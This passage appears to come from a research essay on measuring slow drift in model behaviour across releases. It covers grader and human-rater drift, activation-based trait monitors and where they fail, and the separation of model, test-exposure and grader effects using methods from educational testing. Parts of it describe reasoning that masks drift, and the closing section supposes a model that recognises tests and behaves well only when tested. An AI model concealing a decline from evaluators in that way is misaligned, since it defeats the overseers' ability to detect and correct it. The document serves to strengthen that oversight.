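The open-weight graders were less accurate than the leading models on the general test behind these figures, but the gap largely disappeared on a set of safety questions. A developer testing for harmful behaviour might therefore lose little accuracy by adding an open-weight grader.

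Even very different graders can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study could not identify the cause, but one possibility is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written instructions. If so, every grader that relied on those instructions would make the same mistake, whichever company built it.

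Developers can check some behaviour without a grader. A program can test whether code works or whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep, and it can count how often a model mentions goblins. Developers can sometimes measure honesty this way too, by giving each version a programming task, asking whether its code passed the tests, and comparing the reply with the test log. This covers only one kind of honesty, but the standard can't drift because a grader changed. If later versions make more false claims about the tests while the grader's honesty score stays the same, developers have good reason to suspect the grader.

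### When human standards change

Human labels are the best check on behaviour that takes judgement to assess, but people can change their standards too. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each scientist unknowingly rated one idea in both rounds.

Scientists rated the unchanged idea an average of 0.44 points higher the second time, on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so this could be chance. The title's claim that judgement drifts is therefore stronger than the evidence. The study does clearly show that individuals were so inconsistent that a single scientist's rating had to change by 4.4 points to exceed ordinary noise.

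Correcting for the repeated idea also changed the study's main result. After the first round, the researchers used the ratings to adjust an AI system that selects ideas, and its second selection scored 0.29 points higher. When they subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points. The interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, includes the original gain, so the study doesn't show whether the adjustment helped.

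Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of individual raters' inconsistency, but it doesn't remove a shift that they all share, which could happen if a company rewrites its instructions or if people become used to AI writing. Li points out that after such a shift, the anchor test would still detect disagreement between the grader and the old human scores, but the grader might be following the current standard while the anchors are out of date.

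Anchors can also become less useful as models change. Answers from 2024 may contain few of the mistakes a 2026 model makes, so they won't show whether a new grader handles those mistakes well. A developer needs to add answers from recent versions, including some known to be bad.

When the developer replaces some of its anchors, human raters should score the new ones together with some old ones, without knowing which are which. If they score the old anchors 3 points lower than the original raters did, they are applying a stricter standard, and the developer can adjust for this when comparing new anchors with old ones. If the developer replaced the whole set at once, it would have no way to measure the difference in standards.

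The anchors also need to stay out of the grader's training data. In Singh's study, nearly all the graders were more accurate on questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new. A grader that had learned the anchors could keep matching their human scores while its judgement of other answers changed. Some of the anchors should therefore be sealed, like the test questions.

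## Do measurements inside the model show drift that its answers hide?

Behavioural tests, self-reports and graders all depend on what a model writes. A developer with access to the weights can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In one small reasoning model, these numbers shifted steadily as its training data became more harmful, while its answers barely changed.

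### Finding a direction for a trait

In a typical small model, each layer's activations for one token form a list of about 4,000 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many traits seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space. For example, pushing a model's activations in the direction for sycophancy makes its answers more sycophantic.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use this idea to monitor and control a model's character. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't.

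Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a similar method to detect when narrow training makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions to show it and five to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The trait direction is

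d = (h⁺ − h⁻)/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two kinds of instruction, and dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of one. To measure drift, the team gave the original model and each later copy the same 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations, and calculated how far the average had moved along d:

movement = (later average − original average) · d.

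Suppose there were only two activations instead of 4,000. If they average (5, 6) under instructions to seek power and (2, 2) under the opposite instructions, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If training then moves the average on the neutral prompts from (10, 10) to (11, 12), the model has moved 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 units towards power-seeking.

Comparisons between model versions must use the same prompts because activations also depend on the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured three models' activations along a direction that represents their usual assistant character. All three moved away from that character in conversations about therapy or the philosophy of AI, although their weights did not change.

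### How well the readings predicted harm

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on several data sets and saved copies during training. They called a copy dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. For each model, they fitted a program to predict this percentage from the seven trait readings, then tested it on three data sets they had not used for fitting. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

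The choice of traits affected the error rates. When the team used seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, the program missed 36.9% of the dangerous copies. With a single persona vector for "evil", it missed only 3.7% but wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe copies.

The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same point in 16 and later in four. Its main advantage is that each check takes little compute, so a developer can run it often and run the full behavioural test only when the monitor raises an alarm.

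The monitor also performed much worse under new conditions. When the team applied it without adjustment to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous copy. Refitting it to that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor failed, and refitting did not make it reliable. This is a serious weakness for detecting slow drift, because each release may start from a version that has already drifted a little.

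### What reasoning kept out of the answers

Kaplan used the same internal readings alongside his behavioural tests. He tested the copies of Qwen3.5-9B that he had trained on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers, each with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The table compares the results with those of a copy trained only on correct advice. The internal reading is given as a percentage of the full shift, which is the difference between the readings for copies trained on entirely harmful and entirely correct advice.

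| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest score, reasoning on | Self-interest score, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

At 75% harmful, the drop with reasoning on was too small to detect. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower, which is 71% of the drop at 100% harmful and matches the internal reading. The copy also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off.

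The activations therefore showed drift that the model's usual answers did not, but so did a behavioural test with reasoning off. An outside tester can run that test without access to the weights if the provider lets users switch reasoning off.

Readings matched behaviour less closely for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. At 75% harmful, its power-seeking reading had moved 94% of its full shift. Kaplan describes the model's behaviour as near its full shift too, but its self-interest score had fallen by 18.6 points, 61% of the eventual 30.6.

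### Why a little reasoning made such a difference

Kaplan also limited how long Qwen could reason before it had to answer. At 75% harmful, Qwen's self-interest score dropped 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with 256 tokens of reasoning, which is less than a page of text. Longer reasoning reduced the drop only slightly further. In 87% of the 256-token runs, Kaplan cut Qwen off before it had finished reasoning, so even incomplete reasoning had a large effect.

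To find out whether the content of the reasoning mattered, he replaced it with 256 tokens of filler. In his first attempt, the filler included a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the answers that followed were about the trip. He then used meaningless filler:

| Before the answer | Change in score, 75% harmful | Change in score, 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −22.9 points | −38.5 points |
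| Repeated dots | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| One sentence, repeated | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| The model's own reasoning | −4.7 | −17.5 |

The model's own reasoning clearly hid more of the drift than filler did. The effect of filler is less certain, because results with filler differed significantly from results with no reasoning in only one of the four comparisons.

Kaplan offers three explanations, and more than one may be right. One is that his training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Any reasoning phase, even a row of dots, might then partly restore its older behaviour. Another is that reasoning may let the model's original safety training override the new habit, which would explain why real reasoning restores the older behaviour better than filler does.

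The third explanation is a ceiling effect. The copy trained on correct advice gave the aligned answer 87.8% of the time with reasoning off and 96.6% with it on, so differences between copies are harder to see when reasoning is on. I calculate from Kaplan's figures that harmful training at the 75% level multiplied the odds of a non-aligned answer by about 5.3 with reasoning off. The same increase in odds with reasoning on would have lowered the score by about 12 points. The ceiling could therefore explain more than half the difference between the two settings. Something else must also have contributed, because the observed drop with reasoning on was only 1.2 points.

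If the first explanation is right, training that includes reasoning might change behaviour in both settings, and reasoning would hide less of the drift. Kaplan suggests testing this by adding reasoning to the harmful training examples.

A more worrying possibility is that the model reasons its way to a harmful conclusion and then writes a harmless answer. Kaplan checked for this by having his grader score the end of the reasoning before each self-interest answer. At 75% harmful, only 6 of 349 replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. At 100%, 5 of 335 replies did, while 22 had aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer. This is evidence against deliberate concealment, but Kaplan had checked the grader's accuracy only on answers, and a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what led to its answer.

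Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly because of this concern, Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. Anthropic already runs such monitors in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

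How a tester handles long reasoning can also hide drift. In his main experiments, when Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the reply and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the drop at 75% harmful was 4.4 points, large enough to detect. A developer should therefore test each version with reasoning on and off, and treat unfinished replies the same way every time. Developers also change these settings in products, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's default effort.

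### What else moves an internal reading

A trait reading can change for reasons unrelated to the trait. When Kaplan trained Qwen on only correct medical advice, its power-seeking reading shifted by about twice the amount that harmful answers later contributed. Kaplan says this copy's behaviour had not become less aligned. That is true for self-interest, but with reasoning off, the copy's refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's. The shift in the reading may therefore reflect a real loss of safety, but not an increase in power-seeking.

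Random variation in training also affects the readings. Kaplan trained two copies on the same harmful data with different random seeds, which control chance elements of training. Their power-seeking readings differed by 16% of the full shift, and their corrigibility and confidence readings by just over 20%. When 25% of the training data was harmful, the power-seeking reading moved by 20%, only slightly more than the difference between seeds. Changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%, so an error bar that covers only the choice of prompts would be far too narrow.

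Using several traits together helps separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues trained matched model copies on dangerous and safe advice about extreme sports. For Llama, safe advice moved the readings 72% as far as dangerous advice did, but the pattern across the seven traits differed, and the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

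Both studies were able to use a matched copy of the model as a control because the researchers knew which data was harmful. A developer comparing two releases usually has no such copy, since nobody knows in advance which part of the training will cause drift.

### Comparing versions with different internal coordinates

Kaplan and Nghiem compared copies fine-tuned from the same weights, so a direction in one copy had roughly the same meaning in another. Even so, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes trained on an original model often became less accurate after the model was fine-tuned, but retraining the probes restored most of the lost accuracy. The updated models still represented the relevant distinction, but along a different direction.

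The size of this problem varies between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often a probe scored an unsafe prompt above a safe one. After fine-tuning, that rate fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but by no more than 1.2 points on average for one with 7 billion.

A version pre-trained from scratch is much harder to compare with its predecessor. It starts from new random weights, so the 500th activation in one version has no particular connection with the 500th in the next. Nothing in training makes the new version represent honesty along the same direction as the old one, and it may have a different number of dimensions.

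One solution is to give both models the same texts and fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses such a map, M, to convert a direction d in model A into the direction M·d in model B. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that models' internal representations approximately agree after a rotation, which helps explain why simple maps can work.

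Other methods don't need a separate map for each pair of models. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes activations by their relation to a fixed set of reference texts, then uses those texts to rebuild a trait direction in a new model. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates several models' activations into one shared space, where a single set of probes performed as well as probes fitted to each model separately.

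A direction that works in one model may fail in another. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that make a small Gemma model answer in a particular language and transferred them to a larger Gemma model. The transferred directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

Even a successful transfer doesn't measure drift. A fitted map usually includes an offset that makes the two models' average activations match on the fitting texts. If the new version is more power-seeking on all those texts, the offset will remove the shift, and a reading on similar prompts will show almost no change.

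Finding the trait direction afresh in each version causes a similar problem, because the two readings then have different zero points and units. A developer could try to correct this by measuring where each version's neutral activations fall between the two extremes used to define the trait. In this invented example, power-seeking has risen by 2 units under every kind of instruction:

| | Old version | New version |
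|---|---|---|
| Told not to seek power | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral prompts | 3 | 5 |
| Told to seek power | 10 | 12 |
| Neutral position between the extremes | 30% | 30% |

The neutral position is 30% of the way along the scale both times, because the scale moved with the model. This resembles response shift, where a patient's standard for judging their health changes along with their health. If both versions come from the same pre-trained model, the developer can find a direction in each and measure both versions along both directions. If the versions were pre-trained separately, the developer can refit the monitor to each version's measured behaviour. But Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade that behaviour, so a refitted monitor can reproduce the grader's mistakes.

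Researchers can also look for differences without first choosing which traits to measure. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features, or recurring patterns of activation, from two models at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed a version that reserves some features for each model, because ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared ones. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B and found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Adjusting the Qwen feature switched censorship on or off in Qwen's answers about China.

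This could help a developer find a change that no test covers. However, in simulations with known answers, the new design usually found more of the real differences but also produced more false positives. The differences between two companies' models are also much larger than those slow drift is likely to produce.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it means

Outside testers can't see activations, but some services reveal the log probabilities of a model's most likely next tokens. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to check whether a provider has changed a model. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and repeat this several times on two occasions. The difference between the occasions is

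S = average over tokens of |mean log probability on occasion 1 − mean log probability on occasion 2|.

The values vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because of other requests on the same server. The method therefore shuffles the replies between the two occasions many times to see how large S would be by chance. In experiments on five open models, it could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It had more trouble with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the weights. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods based on the model's answers.

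The team monitored 189 endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of the changes the team asked about. In at least one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens to text.

The method can't show whether a change came from new weights or new server software, or whether it made the model more or less honest. It is little use for comparing named releases, which are already known to differ. It would be more useful for checking that a version hasn't changed between two tests, or that a frozen grader used through an API is still frozen. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. Where they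 are available, a detected change in the grader would give the developer a reason to rescore the anchor set.

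## How can model, test and grader changes be separated together?

Developers often release a new model version and replace the grader at about the same time, and each new version has had more chances to learn from the test. When the model, the grader and the model's exposure to the test all change at every release, the published scores show only the sum of their effects.

In this invented series, true honesty falls by 1 point at each release. Test exposure adds 0.6 points to the reported score and an increasingly lenient grader adds another 0.5, so the score rises by 0.1. Over six releases, the score rises from 90.0% for version 1 to 90.6% for version 7, while true honesty falls by 6 points.

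Other explanations fit the same scores exactly:

| Explanation | True change per release | Exposure | Grader | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is falling | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Honesty is rising slightly | +0.1 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Honesty is rising, but the grader is getting stricter | +0.7 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

Asking a million questions instead of 1,000 would measure the 0.1-point rise more precisely, but it wouldn't show which row is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several different sets of causes would produce the same data.

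### Age, period and generation

Social scientists have the same difficulty when they ask whether people's views depend on their age, the year of the survey (the period) or their year of birth (the cohort). Birth year is the survey year minus age, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed.

Gelman (2009), in *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses*, gives an example from American politics. Suppose that support for the Democrats rises by 1% every year, that people become 1% more Republican with each year of age, and that each birth year is 1% more Republican than the one before. These trends cancel out, so the survey results would look the same with or without them. Researchers therefore have to decide which assumptions are most sensible.

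That choice can determine the answer. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* reviews attempts to separate any real rise in autism from changes in diagnosis, a problem similar to that of a changing grader. Keyes reached an answer by adding a mathematical constraint, but Spiers pointed out that the same method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

Surveys have one advantage over a list of release scores because they cover people of many ages in each year. The straight-line trends for age, period and cohort still can't be separated, but *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains that their bends and jumps can be. A developer with one score per release can't separate even those, because a sudden jump could come from the model, the test or the grader.

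When two causes are almost perfectly correlated, more data helps separate their effects, but very slowly. *Multi-Level Multi-Growth Models* simulated young people who took the same test repeatedly as they grew up. Age and practice had a correlation of 0.998, which multiplied the variance of the estimates by about 200. A study would need roughly 200 times as many people to make up for this, and with a perfect correlation no number would be enough.

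The solution is to make the causes change at different times. Elman and colleagues did this by recruiting newcomers, which let them compare men of the same age with different amounts of practice. *Parameterizing Practice in a Longitudinal Measurement Burst Design to Dissociate Retest Effects* describes another design, in which people take a test several times within a few weeks and repeat this every year. People age little in a few weeks, so changes in that time come mainly from practice. On one reaction-time task, performance was stable from week to week but declined over the years.

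### Solving the invented series

A developer has more freedom than these researchers, because it can combine any version it has kept with any questions and any grader. The simplest model of the results is

**score = version + exposure + grader + noise.**

To separate the first three terms, the developer needs to compare scores that differ in only one of them. Here are the results for the invented series, leaving out noise. In this series, the sealed questions are 1 point harder than the used ones.

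| | Used questions | Sealed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, original grader | 90.0 | – |
| Version 1, today's grader | 93.0 | 92.0 |
| Version 7, today's grader | 90.6 | 86.0 |

Only the 90.0 and the 90.6 appeared in the release reports. The developer gets the other three scores by rescoring version 1's old answers and giving both versions the sealed questions today. It can then calculate each part:

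- **Grader:** 93.0 − 90.0 = +3.0, because the version and its answers are the same.
- **Version:** 86.0 − 92.0 = −6.0, because the grader is the same and neither version has seen the questions.
- **Exposure:** (90.6 − 86.0) − (93.0 − 92.0) = +3.6, which is how much the gap between used and sealed questions has grown.

These add up to the reported rise of 0.6 points. The table is built so that they always add up to the reported rise, so the match is not evidence that the model is right.

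If the grader is frozen, the first two scores for version 1 should match, and rescoring an anchor set would confirm that the grader hadn't changed.

### How exam boards connect old and new tests

Small changes in a test's set-up probably caused a false alarm in American education. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of students across the country. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds fell by more than officials found plausible. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that the likely cause was the design of the 1986 test, which reused questions from 1984 but put them in a different context. The official analysis concluded that a test should not be changed while it is being used to measure change.

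Kolen describes in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* how NAEP then split into two programmes. The main test can follow changes in what schools teach, while a separate test tracks long-term trends with nearly the same questions and procedures each time. Before the split, NAEP had also used "bridge samples", groups of students who took the test under the old conditions when the rest took it under new ones. A developer could rerun version 1 under both the old and new set-ups for the same purpose.

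Test designers use linking, or equating, to put scores from different tests on one scale. *Sequential generalized kernel equating* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, the groups taking the two tests have equal ability, so any difference in their average scores comes from the tests. In the other, the groups may differ in ability, but everyone also answers a shared set of questions, which shows how much of the score difference comes from ability. If neither design is possible, researchers can use other information about the test takers, such as school grades, but this requires stronger assumptions.

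Language models make linking easier because the same model can take every test. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) splits a large pool of questions into subsets and uses models that answered every subset to put them on one scale. In the table above, Version 1 links the two sets of questions in the same way. Its two scores from today's grader show that the sealed questions are 1 point harder.

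### When the parts do not simply add up

The calculation assumes that today's grader is equally lenient with every version. Suppose instead that it adds 3 points to version 1's scores but 5 points to version 7's, because it counts version 7's polished style as honesty. If true honesty had fallen by 8 points, the table would be the same, and the developer would underestimate the fall by 2 points.

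To check whether the parts add up, the developer can have the original grader score version 7 on the sealed questions. If they do, the score should be 83.0, which is 3 points below today's grader. A score of 81.0 would mean the graders differ by 5 points on version 7 instead of the expected 3. A score of 83.0 doesn't rule out that both graders overrate the same style, so the developer still needs human labels for some of version 7's answers.

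Questions can also become easier without anyone editing them. Kolen cites Zwick's example of a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier over the years, probably because the subject was in the news. Students had learned about acid rain without necessarily getting better at science. Similarly, a sealed question about a well-known AI scandal may become easier for later versions trained on text about it, even if nobody leaks the question. The developer could compare both versions on old and new sealed questions, and investigate any question on which the newer version does unusually well.

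*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that a generation's views can't be treated as a separate effect added to age and period, because they come from events that affect people differently at different ages. A grader's leniency is easier to treat as separate, since a developer can change the grader without changing the model. But the effect of that leniency still depends on the answers being graded, so the additive model is best used as a prediction to test.

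### Corrections add noise

A developer who can't run both versions on sealed questions might correct the published scores instead. It could estimate exposure from one study and the grader's leniency from another, then subtract both:

true change = 0.6 − 3.6 − 3.0 = −6.0 points.

If each of the three figures has an independent standard error of 1 point, the result has a standard error of √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.7 points. The minimum detectable drift rises from 2.8 to about 4.8 points.

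For one release, the uncorrected score may be closer to the truth. It is biased by 1.1 points, so its typical error is √(1² + 1.1²), or 1.5 points, compared with 1.7 after correction. But it would show a rise of 0.1 points when honesty has fallen by 1. After six releases the bias is 6.6 points, so correction is clearly better.

The direct comparison on sealed questions avoids most of this extra noise. With 1,000 sealed questions and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' scores, the 6-point fall has a standard error of 1.0. The comparison needs no correction for exposure or for a grader that treats both versions alike. When a developer has the choice, holding the test and grader fixed is better than letting them change and estimating the effects afterwards.

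International school tests don't have that choice, because nobody can retest the students of 2015. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds and adds a "link error" whenever it compares two rounds. As the OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) explains,

SE(change) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + link error²).

The link error between 2015 and 2018 was 3.93 points for reading and 1.51 for science. If a country's average reading score had a standard error of 2.5 points in each round, the standard error of the change would be 3.5 without the link error and 5.3 with it. Even if the country tested every 15-year-old, its average reading score would have to change by 7.7 points for the change to be statistically significant.

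The link error cancels out of comparisons within the same round, such as the gap between girls and boys. It cancels out for a similar reason when a developer tests two model versions together.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Human labels are usually the most expensive part of a test. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gives an example in which each human judgement costs $5 and a full evaluation costs $50,000. It is tempting to save money by having a grader score more answers, but this helps only up to a point. In Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the variance of a corrected accuracy estimate is

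variance ≈ A/B + D/M,

where B is the number of human labels used to measure the grader's errors and M is the number of answers the grader scores. A and D depend on how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. However large M becomes, the error from the human labels, A/B, stays the same.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives the rule that the share of the budget spent on human labels, rather than automatic scores, should equal the share of the estimate's variance that comes from labels. Suppose a developer spends $8,000 on questions and automatic grading and $2,000 on labels, and these contribute 0.5 and 2.0 to the variance. Labels then take 20% of the budget but cause 80% of the variance. If the developer instead spends $5,000 on each, both contributions become 0.8, and the standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.3 points.

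Using a grader sometimes doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. In just 6 of the 56 pairs, correcting the judge's errors would take fewer labels than checking a random sample of answers directly. On a second test, which included images, it would not take fewer labels for any pair. These calculations did not include the cost of the judge or of finding enough wrong answers to label.

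A judge can seem accurate and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 81% of the time, because GPT-5.5 answered about that share of the questions correctly. Correcting Sonnet 5's errors would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's answers directly. The problem may be smaller when measuring drift, since some of a grader's errors cancel when it scores both versions.

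The choice of which answers people label also matters. Choi and colleagues simulated an audit that grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model was. With 200 labels, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points if each group got the same number of labels, and by 2.5 points if larger groups got more. A simple random sample would be off by about 2.8 points. A developer should therefore be wary of using most of its labels on unusual answers, unless it is looking for a particular problem.

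Li's recommended set-up costs about 64% as much as having the expensive grader score every answer, and rescoring anchors accounts for less than a third of that cost. A version with fewer anchors and fewer expensive gradings costs 21% as much as full grading, but it misses most real declines in the product.

Extra answers help most when randomness in the answers causes much of the noise. Kaplan's results suggest that grading each answer repeatedly gains little, but developers who do so can follow *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, which gives more repeats to the answers whose scores vary most. The developer should fund the direct comparison on sealed questions first. It can later add the scores that explain the published trend, provided it has kept the old versions and answers.

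### Testing from outside the company

Outside testers can rescore the answers they saved, but if nobody gave version 1 the sealed questions before the company withdrew it, the table's entries for version 1 on those questions will stay empty.

One option is to test each new version alongside the previous one while both are available, with fresh questions each time, and add up the differences. The errors also accumulate, so if each comparison has a standard error of 1 point, the total over six releases has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A 6-point loss would be only just significant, whereas a direct comparison between versions 1 and 7 would show it much more clearly.

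Another method is to keep an open-weight model as a permanent reference and test it on every new batch of questions. Suppose a company's model scores 90% on the first batch and 85% on a later one, while the reference model falls from 70% to 67%. The reference model hasn't changed, so the later batch must be harder for it.

It would be wrong simply to subtract the reference's 3-point fall from the company's 5-point fall, because the same increase in difficulty has less effect on a model that gets nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, handle this with an S-shaped curve:

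score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply scores change with capability. If α is the same for both batches, the extra difficulty that lowered the reference from 70% to 67% would lower a 90% score to only 88.7%. The remaining fall of 3.7 points would be a real change. Several reference models would give a safer estimate, because a batch can be unusually hard for one model.

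Ho and colleagues used this curve to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although most of the models had scores on only some of the benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero.

Their method is useful for following large changes in general ability over several years, but it is too coarse for slow drift. It gives each model a single number, which can hide a loss in one trait. When they used it to look for sudden accelerations in simulated progress, it raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the runs without an acceleration. If newer models have had more exposure to all the tests, the method will also count that exposure as capability.

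### What these comparisons cannot detect

The scores in the table measure only honesty. Better questions and graders would not have helped OpenAI notice its models' goblin habit if all the questions had been about something else. Keeping a test unchanged for many years makes this worse, because whatever its designers left out stays untested. NAEP's long-term test, for example, kept to outlines written in the mid-1980s while experts' views of what schools should teach changed. Developers therefore also need to read ordinary conversations, follow up on users' complaints and add new tests.

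Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Suppose version 7 is 6 points less honest than version 1 in ordinary use but recognises every test and behaves just well enough to hide the decline. Its scores would match version 1's on sealed questions, with either grader and with human labels. Changing the questions or the grader can't separate the decline from the concealment, because both come with the new version. Separating them would take evidence from situations the model does not recognise as tests, or from inside the model.
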